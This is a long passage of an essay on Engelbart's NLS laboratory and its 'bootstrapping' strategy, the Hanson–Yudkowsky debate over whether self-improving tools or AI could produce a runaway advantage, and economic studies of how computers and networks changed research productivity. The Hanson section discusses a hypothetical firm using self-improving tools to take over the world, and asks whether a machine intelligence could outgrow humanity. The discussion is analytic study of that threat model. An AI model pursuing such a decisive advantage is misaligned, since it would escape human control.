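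The experimenters did not claim to have found the best kind of device. Their light pen had a clumsy mounting and sometimes picked up light from a neighbouring character, and they blamed the joystick's poor results in one mode partly on their own software. Some of the experienced subjects had also used the devices often, which may have favoured whichever one the laboratory preferred. Card, English and Burr (1978) noted that the 1967 study gave no indication of how much its measurements varied, which makes it hard to tell real differences from chance. They also wrote, mistakenly, that it had not investigated the distance to the target. The 1967 paper, which English also co-wrote, reports a test for an effect of distance that found no significant correlation.

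Later accounts from the laboratory left out most of these qualifications. Engelbart and English wrote in 1968 that experiments had shown the mouse to be better than a light pen or a joystick. Engelbart (1973) said that it had beaten all its competitors, though he added that small conveniences seemed to have decided the result, such as the mouse staying where the user left it and being easy to take hold of again. He also thought that a skilled typist might do even better by selecting text from the keyboard.

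English, Engelbart and Berman recognised that faster pointing matters only for what it contributes to larger tasks. They said the proper measure of their design work was the improvement in those tasks, which their experiment did not measure. Their result concerns the first step in the loop from tools to better toolmakers, where a tool changes one of the user's tasks.

### Improving the improving

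Engelbart later divided an organisation's work into three activities. The A activity is its ordinary business, the B activity improves how it does that business, and the C activity improves how it makes improvements. For a car manufacturer, designing a car is A and introducing a better drafting system is B. Working out how to choose and introduce such systems more quickly is C.

A gain in B makes ordinary work more productive once, while a gain in C can make every later improvement to B easier or quicker, which is why Engelbart cared so much about C. In his laboratory, writing a budget in NLS was A, and adding a feature that made budgets easier to write was B. Tree Meta was closer to C, because it reduced the work of making the languages in which the team wrote NLS. The boundaries between the three were unusually blurred there, since the laboratory's business was building tools for improvement.

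To show that bootstrapping had sped up the improvement of tools, Engelbart would have had to compare the effort behind similar improvements at different dates, such as the hours it took to design, write and debug a new editing feature in 1964 and in 1970, and allow for changes in staff and equipment. Nobody seems to have published such a measurement. The Doug Engelbart Institute says that his strategy for accelerating innovation proved very effective, but gives no rate of improvement to support this.

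Counting what the laboratory produced would not be enough. Barnes writes that the system changed every six to eight months, but that figure doesn't show how large the changes were or what they cost. She also reports that an electronic journal the team kept in NLS had 30,000 catalogue numbers five years after the laboratory joined the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. That is good evidence that people used the journal, but they could have filled it without getting better at building software.

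Better hardware is another complication. The computer the team had in 1963 held about 8,000 words of 12 bits in its memory and cost well over $100,000. The one it had in 1968 held about 65,000 words of 24 bits, about sixteen times as much. The laboratory bought this improvement, so even if its programmers had measurably sped up between those years, much of the gain might have come from a machine that could hold more of their work at once.

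### How the laboratory came apart

Constant change was hard on the team, which was building a system, learning to use it and changing how its members worked together, all at the same time. Barnes describes technological, psychological and social pressures on the team, which eventually brought in psychologists and sociologists as observers and facilitators. The psychologists noticed that people resisted learning a new system but were just as unwilling to give it up once they had learned it. This was awkward for bootstrapping, which required the team to keep giving up what it had just learned.

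Engelbart was prepared to demand a lot from users. In his 1973 paper he argued that designers often gave too much weight to making systems easy to learn. He thought greater speed would justify the training for commands that people use all day, and he expected serious knowledge workers to master special languages that might take years to learn. He pointed out that nobody expects to drive a car safely without instruction. Unlike drivers, though, the laboratory's users had to relearn their controls every six to eight months. The laboratory estimated that the keyset became worth using after only about five hours of practice, so the continual change in methods was probably the larger burden.

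Several members of the team left for Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), and Barnes attributes their departure to these pressures. English was there by March 1973, experimenting with more advanced mice and keysets. ARPA later stopped funding the laboratory, and the staff fell from about 35 at its height to a dozen. In the end only Engelbart was left with the software. Tymshare acquired the commercial rights, in 1978 by Barnes's account, and sold NLS as an office system called Augment. Its users included the US Air Force, but it ran on large computers, and its business shrank when personal computers spread in the 1980s.

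Many features of NLS survived elsewhere. Millions of people came to use a mouse, though the keyset never caught on. Engelbart complained in 1988 that companies had taken up parts of NLS and had only recently begun to recognise its central ideas, such as linking and recorded discussion within one system that served whole teams. He also thought people could take generations to discover all the useful changes in their methods that a major new technology makes possible. If so, thirteen years of development at SRI were far too few to find out how much NLS could do for its users.

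### Hanson's question

In 2008 Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that would use its tools to rapidly improve those same tools until it could more or less take over the world. He asked what would convince people that such a plan was reasonable, and named Engelbart as the person who had come closest to carrying it out.

Engelbart understood unusually early that computer tools could improve one another, and he foresaw in some detail what the tools would look like. He then led a skilled team for years and built working systems, but no runaway improvement in tools followed. Hanson acknowledged that Engelbart had never predicted that his team would take over the world, but asked what odds anyone should have given a runaway at the time if these conditions were close to ideal for one. He implied that people should be wary of expecting one from a small group with a new and promising kind of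 tool, including artificial intelligence.

The laboratory's technical vision may have been close to ideal, but its other conditions were not. It had a few dozen people at most, depended heavily on one sponsor, and used expensive, slow computers. In 1969 it also took on running an information centre for the Arpanet. One commenter on Hanson's post doubted that a lack of foresight had held the group back, and suspected that the group had been weak in business. Others might have adopted NLS sooner if it had run on cheap machines.

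The laboratory's fate is therefore compatible with very different values of the feedback gain k. Suppose the first round of changes to NLS made the team 10% more effective. The fifth round would add about 6.6% if k were 0.9, and about 12.2% if k were 1.05. The improvements shrink each round in the first case and grow in the second, but after five rounds a team that did not measure its own productivity could hardly tell which was happening. Either process would stop if the sponsor withdrew and the programmers left.

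Hanson's example counts against very large gains. If each round had doubled what the team could do, a few years of poor funding would not have hidden it, and rival organisations would have had a strong reason to copy the whole method, not just the mouse. The case is much weaker evidence about modest gains, or about what a larger and better-funded team would have achieved. Hanson chose it because it was unusually favourable, so its failure is more informative than an ordinary laboratory's would be, though it is still only one case.

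### The hidden part of thought

Yudkowsky agreed that a runaway had been unlikely, but he attributed this to the kind of tool Engelbart was building. People can notice and rearrange the words and other symbols they think with, but thinking also depends on brain processes they cannot observe. For example, a person can decide to say the word "apple" but cannot inspect how the visual cortex lets them picture an apple upside down. Yudkowsky thought that Engelbart, like many artificial intelligence researchers at the time, had mistaken the visible symbols for most of thinking.

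Yudkowsky agreed with Engelbart that being able to cut and paste text is a great help. But if Engelbart had overestimated tenfold how much of the work of writing is struggling with the typewriter, he argued, a hoped-for improvement of 20% would be only 2%, because the computer does not help the writer think of good arguments. Much of that creative work might happen in the shower. If inventing better computers also depends mainly on such work, each improvement in computers does very little to speed up the next.

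The tenfold overestimate was a supposition, and Yudkowsky admitted that he was inferring a great deal that his single source, a paper, did not state. The little evidence from the period is mixed. Licklider estimated that preparation took 85% of his "thinking" time, which would leave a great deal for a computer to speed up. But he recorded only his working hours, so an idea that came to him in the shower would not have appeared in his record.

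A tool can also help with difficult work without touching the hidden processes. Few people can multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads, but most can do it with a pencil and a method learned at school. The paper stores the numbers, and the method breaks the problem into steps that an ordinary brain can manage. Engelbart hoped that new ways of arranging ideas would bring similar gains, which a calculation of the time saved on typing leaves out. His difficulty is that nobody has a comparable written method for inventing things.

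Programming also stood to gain more from NLS than essay writing did. Programmers in the 1960s spent much of their day entering code, finding errors and waiting for results, and NLS helped with those tasks. The tenfold discount may therefore have been too severe for programming, the activity that mattered most to the loop.

Yudkowsky added that Engelbart's kind of talent was rare. At Microsoft, he said, 43 people had a say in the shutdown menu of Windows Vista, and after more than a year of debate they produced a few hundred lines of code and an unimpressive menu. No software had yet turned an average user into an Engelbart, and he thought that doing so would probably require rewiring the brain. The menu is weak evidence that such talent is rare, because it could equally show that large organisations waste talent. By the Doug Engelbart Institute's account, Engelbart himself thought that people's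 habits, conventions and organisations were much harder to change than their tools. Both men therefore saw the main obstacle as human, but Engelbart believed that people could gradually remove it.

### One speed-up, or many?

Yudkowsky compared Engelbart's tools to an optimising compiler, which rewrites a program to do the same thing faster. A compiler run on its own code may become 50% faster, but it still makes the same changes to any program, so running it on itself again doesn't speed it up any further. Similarly, a mouse might speed up an engineer's work without making the engineer any better at inventing the next device.

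Yudkowsky noted an exception for a compiler that normally runs out of time, which could use its extra speed to search for more optimisations. On his assumptions, an initial gain of 20% would grow to 24% and then 24.8%, but never exceed 25%.

The comparison works well for a single feature. Once a computer has taken over retyping, a better version of that feature cannot save the same hours again. The comparison works less well for the laboratory as a whole, because people kept finding new things for NLS to do. Storing programs as outlines, for instance, gave programmers a new way to read their own code. But to keep the loop going, the team had to find new improvements at least as valuable as the old ones, and its tools did not guarantee that it would.

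In a comment, Hanson doubted that office workers had gained only 10% since 1950, even at making computer tools. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the 10% as a generous estimate of how much smarter a computer makes its user, and that people with computers were obviously far more productive at some tasks, such as difficult integrals. He cared about the part of the gain that goes into tools for making further tools, and he thought office work contributed little to that. He doubted that computer science would be far behind if nobody had invented the mouse, since some programmers still swore by Emacs, a text editor that can work entirely from the keyboard.

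Emacs is a good reason not to give the mouse much credit, but it is itself a computer tool, and programmers without any text editor would be in a very different position. Hanson's question is still fair, and neither he nor Yudkowsky had a measurement that would answer it. Another commenter, a former office worker, guessed that his firm had been perhaps a third as productive as his grandparents' generation, because computers let staff generate many approximate solutions, from which managers then chose for political reasons. His figure is only an impression, but his account illustrates how an office can waste the advantage of a faster tool.

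### A small team in a large world

Even a tool that did help engineers make better tools might not put its inventors ahead. Yudkowsky pointed out that any small team gets most of its technology from outside. If it creates only 1% of the progress it uses, making its members 50% more productive speeds up its overall progress by just 0.5%, because the other 99% arrives at the same rate as before. He thought such a small advantage would be unnoticeable, since companies and universities routinely hinder their own scientists enough to waste more than 10% of their potential.

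This is his most persuasive argument about Engelbart's laboratory, although the 1% is only an illustration. The team wrote its own languages and built its own display system, but it could not design better processors or cheaper memory. The sixteenfold increase in memory between 1963 and 1968 came from manufacturers whose work did not depend on NLS. The laboratory also could not keep its own contribution to itself, because staff who left for PARC took what they had learned with them.

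The argument does not apply to a tool that everyone uses. If engineers throughout the industry became 50% more productive at improving computers, the gain would affect nearly all the progress each of them depends on. Yudkowsky similarly observed that a company can keep a 10% advantage for its own staff or sell the product and give many people 10%. The fraction of progress made in-house determines whether one team can pull ahead of the rest, not whether better tools speed up the field.

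Several commenters thought the field was the right place to look. One replied to Yudkowsky that Engelbart and many others had more or less succeeded, because the internet, search engines and the rest of modern computing together made up the tool Hanson had imagined. Nobody could arrange two billion transistors on a new chip without using existing chips. Another argued that people and computers together were building the next generation of people and computers, and the explosion had already started.

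These commenters were right that computers help make better computers, but that alone does not show that k is above 1. Another commenter conceded that editors help people build better editors, "but not by much", and said a much better editor requires better concepts, which no one knew how to automate.

Yudkowsky answered that humanity was indeed growing explosively compared with the rest of the biosphere. He was asking whether a single machine intelligence could do the same compared with humanity, and he warned against using one word for both kinds of growth. The same distinction applies to Engelbart's laboratory. Its decline is some evidence about whether a small group can use its own tools to advance faster than everyone else, but it is hardly evidence about computing as a whole, which kept improving at PARC and elsewhere after ARPA stopped funding NLS.

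## How computers entered research and what they did for researchers

Scientists who took up computers after the Second World War usually began with one task, often a calculation that was holding them up, and moved on to others as machines became cheaper. Most never used NLS. Economists later measured some of what scientists gained from computers. The best evidence comes from the 1980s, when universities joined a computer network in different years, and from a few fields with records of both their results and the computing power used to produce them.

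### Arithmetic, counting and simulation

In 1820, Thomas de Colmar patented the arithmometer, the first calculator to sell in large numbers. It was as big as an upright piano, and its main users were insurance companies and scientists. Nordhaus puts production at about 500 by 1865. He once tried a variant and gave up after an hour without completing an addition. Later machines with keys sold far better. He estimates that manufacturers had made about 8,200 calculating devices of all kinds except the abacus by 1900, and about 910,000 by 1920.

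In the late 1880s, Herman Hollerith designed a punched-card tabulator for statisticians. In a US government test in 1889, it processed 10,491 cards in five and a half hours, about one every two seconds. It only counted how many people fell into each category and could not subtract, multiply or divide. But it counted much faster than any other method, and the government used it for the 1890 census.

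Before the Second World War, calculating machines had only a moderate advantage over people. Nordhaus sets a person's calculating speed at 1, roughly that of someone who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. On this scale, the best pre-war machines reached between 10 and 100. Even in 1946, at a contest in Tokyo, a champion abacus user from the Japanese postal ministry beat the US Army's most expert electric calculator operator in Japan. The champion took 75 seconds on average to add fifty numbers, while the American took 120.

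The electronic machines that followed were much faster than any abacus user. Nordhaus's median machine was about 1,700 times as fast as a person in the 1940s, about 118,000 times in the 1950s and nearly three million times in the 1960s. Computing also became cheaper. A million of his standard computations would take a person 278 hours. Having a machine do them cost about as much as three hours of labour in the 1940s, ten seconds in the 1960s and thirty billionths of a second by the early 2000s.

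These prices are for computations, which are only part of what a scientist needs to get an answer. Nordhaus left out the cost of software and of equipment for getting data in and out, as well as what they contributed. Someone who spent three weeks writing and correcting a program that ran for a minute would hardly have noticed if it had run in a second. Fortran, the first high-level programming language, dates from 1954. It let people write formulas in something close to ordinary algebra, which reduced the work of programming, but his figures do not include that saving.

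Fast arithmetic was most valuable where it made new calculations possible, as in weather forecasting. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, cite an estimate that solving even the earliest numerical forecasting models by hand would have required 204,800 people. No weather service employed that many clerks, so computers made numerical forecasting practical rather than replacing people who already did it. Licklider had this benefit in mind when he complained of choosing his problems by how much clerical work they involved.

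Computers similarly changed how geophysicists look for oil. Geophysicists map what lies underground by sending waves into the earth and recording how different rocks reflect them. They began modelling rock this way in the 1950s, but even in the 1970s computers could not solve the full equations for complicated formations, so geophysicists pieced together a volume of rock from flat slices. Three-dimensional modelling became possible by 1982, and by 1991 geophysicists could also follow changes over time. According to figures that Thompson and his colleagues quote, about 70% of wells succeed when drillers use three-dimensional methods, against 30–35% when they do not. Part of this gap may reflect the choice of site, since companies presumably use the better method where they expect to find oil.

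Automatic instruments increased the amount of work that only a computer could do. Weather forecasters now draw on more than 10,000 surface stations, some of them unmanned, along with 7,000 ships, 3,000 specially equipped airliners and about 200 research satellites. Their supercomputers combine the readings into a single description of the atmosphere before the forecast begins.

### Networks and software

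Computers began to change how researchers communicated after 1969, when the US Defense Department created the Arpanet. Access was restricted, so universities built their own networks. The most widely used was BITNET, which began in May 1981 with the City University of New York and Yale. It carried email, mailing lists and data files, and was open to scholars in every field. *Restructuring Research* (Agrawal and Goldfarb, 2006) followed 270 US universities and found that 66 were connected to BITNET by 1984, 183 by 1987 and 225 by 1990.

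The richest universities connected first. *The Impact of Information Technology on Scientists' Productivity, Quality and Collaboration Patterns* (Ding, Levin and colleagues, 2009) traced the spread of BITNET through 430 institutions that employed life scientists. Nearly all of the top 25 had it within about five years, but only half of those ranked below 50 had it by 1990. At its peak in 1991–92, BITNET linked about 1,400 organisations in 49 countries, and by the mid-1990s the internet had overtaken it.

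Researchers moved their writing onto computers over the same decade, as personal computers and the typesetting program TeX spread. Email took longer to become normal in some academic fields. Ding and colleagues describe a study by Butler and colleagues of working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research, a US organisation of economists. None of the papers gave an author's email address before January 1997, and almost all did from January 1999. Many economists had surely used email earlier, so these dates probably mark when they began to expect one another to use it.

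Libraries went online too. In *The diffusion of IT in higher education*, Winkler, Levin and Stephan used four surveys of life scientists between 1983 and 2003 to study whether each scientist's institution had network access, electronic library resources and JSTOR, a database of electronic journals. Ding and colleagues, including all three researchers, later summarised the study as finding only limited evidence that scientists at institutions with such technology published more.

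Few researchers now work without software. In 2014 the Software Sustainability Institute, a British body that advises on research software, surveyed researchers at 15 universities in the Russell Group, an association of research-intensive universities. It did so because nobody knew how much software researchers used (Hettrick, 2014, *It's impossible to conduct research without software*). *Researchers relying on DIY software programs* (Times Higher Education, 2014) reports that 92% used research software, 69% said their work would not be practical without it, and 56% wrote some of their own. Of those who wrote their own, 21% had no training in software development.

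Nangia and Katz examined 40 papers published in *Nature* in early 2016. Distant Reader's *Software matters* reports that 32 of them mentioned software, on average about six or seven pieces each. The sample is small, and the share of papers that used software is probably higher than the share that mentioned it, because authors often leave out programs they consider too ordinary.

Dependence on a tool doesn't show how much it helps. A chemist whose spectrometer sends its readings only to a computer can't work without software, even if she would have reached the same conclusions from a paper chart. She would give the same answer to the survey whether the computer had doubled her output or left it unchanged. More than half of these researchers wrote software, which is more relevant to the loop from tools to toolmakers because it means many scientists make tools as part of their ordinary work.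 But a program written for one analysis and then abandoned doesn't improve anyone else's tools.

### Engineers who joined the network

To measure a technology's effect, economists need to know what would have happened without it. Agrawal and Goldfarb used the fact that universities joined BITNET in different years. They collected 16,495 papers published between 1981 and 1991 in seven leading electrical engineering journals, and asked whether two universities wrote more papers together once both were on the network.

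They compared pairs of universities using a method known as difference-in-differences. Suppose that two universities have a 2% chance of publishing a joint paper in any given year, and that this rises to 4% after both connect. Over the same period, the chance for pairs without a connection rises from 2% to 3%. The general trend accounts for one percentage point of the increase, so the method attributes the other point to the network. (These percentages are invented.) Agrawal and Goldfarb did this for 36,315 pairs over eleven years by fitting an equation of the form

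chance of a joint paper = pair's usual level + level for that year + β × (1 if both have BITNET, otherwise 0) + other factors.

Joint papers became about 50% more likely after both universities had connected. Adjusting for changes in each department's spending, doctorates, postdoctoral researchers and single-author papers lowered the estimate to about 40%.

Universities chose when to connect, so a department that was improving anyway might have bought network access and found new partners at about the same time. If ambitious universities simply did more of everything, collaboration should have risen when only one member of a pair had joined, but Agrawal and Goldfarb found no significant effect until both had. They also found that collaboration did not rise in the years before connection. It began to increase in the year after connection and rose substantially in the two years after that.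 They had no random or accidental cause of connection to use, so they could not entirely rule out other explanations, but the timing fits well with the network having caused the increase.

The gains were uneven. Agrawal and Goldfarb divided the universities into three equal groups by their earlier research funding from the National Science Foundation. Joint papers between a top university and a middle one became 133% more likely. Pairs of middle universities also gained, but pairs of top universities did not gain significantly, even though they produced the most research.

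Collaboration increased most between top and middle universities in the same area, such as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Northeastern University in Boston, even though email saves more trouble for people who live far apart. Agrawal and Goldfarb suggest that researchers divided the work. A professor at a well-funded university might win the grant and supervise the expensive equipment, then send the data to a colleague across town for analysis. The two could still meet to discuss ideas, so email added to their meetings. In a sample of 163 collaborations, many of the partners had previously been at the same institution, often as professor and student, so the network seems to have been especially useful to people who already knew one another.

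Middle-ranked universities also published more papers in the seven journals after they connected to BITNET. But the journals printed fewer papers in 1991 (1,401) than in 1981 (1,989), so more papers from one university meant fewer from others. Agrawal and Goldfarb therefore say they cannot tell whether BITNET made research more productive overall, although they can show that it changed who took part.

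### Life scientists and the problem of counting papers

Ding and colleagues followed 3,771 individual life scientists from 1969 to 1993, which let them count everything a scientist published and not just papers in a fixed set of journals. For each year they recorded how many papers a scientist published, the average standing of the journals and the number of new co-authors. They compared scientists who had BITNET at their university with scientists who did not, allowing for field, experience, past publications and the rank of the employer. They made the same comparison based on whether the university had registered an internet domain name.

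On average, neither technology was associated with a significant increase in papers, but some groups did gain. Access to BITNET raised the output of scientists by 17% at universities ranked 26 to 50 and by 6% at lower-ranked ones. Scientists at the top 25 published no more than before. Women published about 13% more with BITNET, a significantly larger gain than men's, and scientists nine to fourteen years past their doctorates published about 16% more. Ding and colleagues suggest that the network helped most where people had few colleagues nearby or could not easily move or travel.

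At the top 25 universities, BITNET raised the average impact factor of the journals scientists published in by 11%. Impact factor measures how often other researchers cite a journal. These scientists did not write more papers, so a count of papers alone would not show the gain.

The 2010 journal version, *The Impact of Information Technology on Academic Scientists' Productivity and Collaboration Patterns*, uses a smaller sample of 3,114 scientists at 314 institutions. It reports that BITNET had a positive effect on productivity overall, with larger effects for women and for scientists outside elite institutions. The University of Missouri–St. Louis, where two of the researchers worked, reported that BITNET raised publications at the lowest-ranked institutions by 18% relative to the highest-ranked (UMSL 2011). The average effect is probably not large, since it does not appear in the earlier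 version of the study.

A few of the working paper's results for particular groups are also likely to look significant by chance, because it covers about sixty combinations of two technologies, three outcomes and ten overlapping groups. The gain at middle-ranked universities is the most credible, because Agrawal and Goldfarb used a different method and found much the same thing among engineers.

A scientist's list of papers can grow without any increase in research. Suppose four biologists each write one paper a year alone, then form two pairs that each write two papers a year. The four still produce four papers a year, but each biologist now has two to their name, so productivity appears to double if we count the papers listed under each scientist.

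A study by Adams and colleagues, cited by Ding and colleagues, found that the average science paper from the 110 leading US research universities had 2.77 authors in 1981 and 4.24 in 1999. That growth alone would lengthen each scientist's list of papers by about half, even if the total number of papers rose no faster than the number of scientists. Ding and colleagues counted a paper in full for each author they followed, and the scientists at middle-ranked universities who published 17% more with BITNET also gained 13% more new co-authors. Part of their extra output may therefore reflect more authors per paper. They may also have done better research because they worked with better-suited partners, but a count of papers cannot separate the two effects.

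### From papers to patents

Papers may lead to nothing outside the university, so it helps to look at inventions too. In *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation*, Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger (2022) used the same staggered spread of BITNET to study patents. After a university joined, inventors connected to the university patented substantially more. The increase was in patents closely related to science and came mainly from new teams.

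Wernsdorf and colleagues also looked for effects where the network should have had none. They found no increase in patenting by corporate inventors with no university connection, or in patents far removed from science. A local economic boom or a general rise in patenting would probably have increased both. This is good evidence that easier communication among academics led to some additional inventions, although patent counts are a poor measure of how valuable they were.

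Kleis, Chwelos and colleagues (2012), in *Information technology and intangible output*, analysed US data for 1987 to 1997, treating innovation as something a firm produces from its inputs, including information technology. They used a Cobb–Douglas production function, in which output equals a constant multiplied by each input raised to some power. If the power on information technology were 0.2, for example, a firm that spent 1% more on it would produce about 0.2% more innovation if its other inputs stayed the same.

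Such an equation is useful to a manager deciding what to buy, but it is harder to draw conclusions about progress from it. A firm with promising ideas may buy more computers because it expects to need them, in which case the ideas explain both the spending and the patents. A firm may also use its computers to patent something a few months before a rival would have, which raises its patent count but hardly advances the industry. Spending is also a poor measure of computing power because, as Thompson and his colleagues point out, a dollar buys exponentially more of it over time, so two firms with the same budget ten years apart have very different machines.

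### Steady gains from exponentially more computing

Thompson and colleagues avoided both measurement problems by comparing computing power with results. They counted the operations computers performed rather than the money spent on computers, and they chose five fields where the quality of results can be measured. Chess and Go programs have Elo ratings, which players earn by winning games. Weather forecasts can be checked against the actual temperature. In protein folding, researchers predict a molecule's three-dimensional shape, and judges score the prediction from 0 to 100 by how closely it matches the real one. For oil, the team used the success rate of BP's exploratory offshore wells.

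| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation in results that computing explains | Yearly growth in computing used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 38% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 95% |
| Weather, three days ahead | Error smaller by a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 94% | 51% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 145% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85%, after removing the trend over time | 70% |

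The relationship in each field is

result = a + b × log₁₀(computing power),

where b is the gain in the second column. For chess, a is 1,078 and computing power is the number of positions a program examines per second. A program that examines 1,000 should have a rating of about 1,800. With 10,000 it should reach about 2,050, and with 100,000 about 2,290. The first of these improvements took 9,000 more positions a second and the next took 90,000, although both were worth 242 points. Each additional unit of computing therefore adds less than the one before, in inverse proportion to how much the program already has.

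Progress in computer chess was steady only because computing power grew exponentially. Programs used 38% more of it each year, or about ten times as much every seven years. That growth would add about 34 points a year to their ratings, which actually rose by about 38. If programmers had instead added the same number of positions to the search each year, progress would have kept slowing.

In chess and weather forecasting, each improvement multiplies the amount of calculation required. A chess program looks ahead through the possible moves, then the possible replies, and so on. If each player had ten moves to choose from, looking four moves ahead would mean examining 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead would mean examining a million. Weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes, and halving the length, width and height of each box produces eight times as many boxes. The European Centre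 for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts reduced the width of its boxes from 210 kilometres in 1979 to 9 in 2016. Meteorologists would like to reduce it to one kilometre and add much finer detail in other respects, which would take about 2,000 times as much computing. If the past relationship between computing and accuracy held, that would make a three-day forecast about 1.1 degrees Fahrenheit more accurate.

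Researchers could afford to use more computing because it kept getting cheaper. If the price falls as fast as use rises, results improve steadily on the same budget, but if the price stops falling, each further step costs ten times as much as the last. In practice, these fields spent far more over time because their use grew faster than the price fell. Thompson and his colleagues expect progress to slow in many fields as cheaper hardware becomes harder to obtain. Coyle and Hampton found that the cost of computing has fallen more slowly since the mid-2010s, which makes this a practical concern.

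Whether the pattern looks disappointing depends partly on the scale. Elo ratings are logarithmic. A player rated 242 points above an opponent should score about 80%, which means odds of about four to one, and another 242 points multiply those odds by four again. Each tenfold increase in computing therefore improves the odds fourfold, so the gain measured in odds is not linear. This objection does not apply to weather forecasts, because degrees are not a logarithmic scale. "Linear" progress therefore means different things in chess and forecasting.

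### How much of the credit belongs to computing

The percentages in the table measure how closely results followed computing power, but two things that rise together will follow each other closely whatever the cause. Programmers improved their methods over the same decades, so an equation that contains only computing power attributes much of the effect of those improvements to computing power. Thompson and his colleagues partly accept this, saying that their figures include the changes in algorithms needed to make use of more computing.

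In chess those changes were large. Thompson and his colleagues cite a calculation that a modern program running on an ordinary 1994 personal computer would have played as well as the world champion Garry Kasparov. IBM needed a supercomputer that examined 200 million positions a second to beat him. In Go, where computing explains only about half the variation, a better method of searching through moves markedly improved play in 2006.

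In 1972, US forecasts of the temperature three days ahead were wrong by 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit on average, and by 2017 the error had fallen to 3.0. At a reduction of a third of a degree for each tenfold increase in computing power, growth in computing would account for about 2.7 of the 2.8 degrees of improvement. That leaves only about 0.1 degrees for satellites, better observations and better physics, all of which one would expect to have helped.

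Thompson and his colleagues have evidence that computing caused improvements. Before buying a new machine, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) can let its old one run for two hours on a forecast that must be ready in one, and see whether the result is better. Because only the amount of computing changes, the test shows directly whether more of it improves the forecast. Thompson and his colleagues add that organisations would not have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on these systems unless they were convinced that the systems worked. This evidence supports the claim that more computing helps, but it does not establish how much of half a century's progress came from computing.

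The protein and oil results are the weakest. Thompson and his colleagues went through about 200 papers on protein prediction and found usable figures on computing in only five cases. Two of the five are versions of AlphaFold, a machine-learning system that differed from its predecessors in its method as well as in the amount of computing it used. For oil, they planned to study four companies but dropped three because the data were too sparse or unreliable.

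In the BP estimates, the success rate for a given amount of computing fell by 14 percentage points a year as drillers used up the easy sites. Growth in computing of 70% a year added about 10 points, so the computers helped enormously but the success rate still declined. These numbers come from an attempt to separate two strong opposing trends in a single company's records, and they cannot be right over long periods, since two decades of such gains would add up to about 200 percentage points. But there is nothing odd about computers helping while results get worse, and someone who looked only at the success rate would have concluded that the computers were useless.

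### Better results and the people behind them

Better forecasts are a result of research, but research productivity also depends on how many people it took to produce them. Thompson and his colleagues considered using an idea production function, which relates the growth of knowledge or technology to research effort and the level already reached. They decided against it because they had measured how well systems performed, not how well they performed per unit of input.

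NOAA's staff numbers are a poor measure of the labour behind its forecasts. NOAA had nearly 13,000 employees in 1997 and 11,000 in 2015, and its forecasts improved over that period, so each employee seems to have achieved more. But most of its staff do not work on forecasting models, and many people who improved the forecasts never worked for NOAA. Other organisations built the satellites, university scientists studied the atmosphere, and engineers at semiconductor companies designed the chips. When a weather service replaces clerks with a supercomputer, some of the labour moves to the supercomputer's manufacturer and its suppliers.

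The same difficulty affects the studies of networks. Agrawal and Goldfarb could show that a university gained partners, and Ding and colleagues could show that some scientists published more papers, but neither study could measure the total effort and progress of a whole field. That requires a measure of progress that does not depend on the number of authors on a paper, and a count of researchers that includes the people who make the tools.

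## How research productivity is measured, and how far it fell

Bloom and colleagues measured progress by results, such as crop yields and the output of the whole economy. They started from an equation that holds by definition:

growth rate of technology = research productivity × effective researchers.

The equation alone reveals nothing about research. The findings come from measuring how growth and research effort changed over time.

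### Jones's argument of 1995

The method grew out of a dispute about economic theory. Clancy, in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, notes that the paper was ostensibly a test of a prediction from certain growth models, but became famous for showing how much more research each improvement now takes. In those models, which include Paul Romer's of 1990 and Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt's of 1992, growth is proportional to the number of researchers:

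growth rate = α × researchers,

where α is a constant. If 10,000 researchers produce growth of 1% a year, 20,000 produce 2%, and they go on producing 2% for as long as they stay at work. A permanent subsidy that doubled the number of researchers would double the growth rate permanently.

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones, who later co-wrote the paper with Bloom, pointed out that this did not fit the US record. As Bloom and colleagues restate the problem, growth in income per person since 1870 and in total factor productivity (TFP) since the 1930s has been fairly steady or even falling, while research effort has grown enormously. If α were constant, growth should have accelerated. It did not, so α, which is research productivity in this equation, must have fallen.

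Jones and others proposed models in which research gets harder as technology advances:

growth rate = α × A^(−β) × researchers.

Here A is the level of technology and β is the diminishing-returns exponent. If β is 3, a 1% improvement in technology lowers research productivity by about 3%. To keep growth steady, the number of researchers must grow three times as fast as the technology, so growth of 1.5% a year requires 4.5% more researchers each year. If their number levelled off, technology would still improve, but its growth rate would gradually fall towards zero.

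### What to count as progress and effort

For the whole economy, Bloom and his colleagues measured progress by the growth of total factor productivity (TFP), using a method that Robert Solow introduced in 1957. Suppose output grows by 3% a year, labour by 1% and capital by 3%, and that workers receive two thirds of national income and owners of capital one third. The extra labour accounts for two thirds of a percentage point of growth and the extra capital for one point. The remaining 1.3 points are TFP growth.

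TFP is a residual, so it includes anything that raises output without more labour or capital. A new technology does this, but so does moving workers from badly run firms to better ones. US government statisticians also subtract an estimate of what research spending contributed to output. Bloom and his colleagues added that contribution back because it was part of what they wanted to measure.

Ideas have no natural unit, so there is no direct way to count how many new staplers equal one transistor. Following a convention in growth theory, the four economists defined an idea as a proportional improvement, so that a steady flow of ideas produces steady exponential growth. A seed that raises a field's yield from 50 bushels to 51 is a 2% improvement. Once the field yields 150 bushels, a new seed has to add three bushels to be an equal improvement.

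"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research output as percentage growth. It describes this as a convenient definition and says that a more accurate title would have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. US crop yields roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, so counting bushels instead of percentages would make the fall in research productivity over that period about half as large.

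They divided research spending by a wage because an ordinary adjustment for inflation would be misleading. Suppose a country has 1,000 researchers who produce growth of 2% a year, and wages rise by 2% a year after inflation. After 35 years the inflation-adjusted research budget has doubled, but it still pays for 1,000 researchers who produce 2% growth. Dividing growth by that budget would make research productivity appear to have halved. Dividing the budget by the wage first gives 1,000 researchers in both years, so measured productivity is unchanged.

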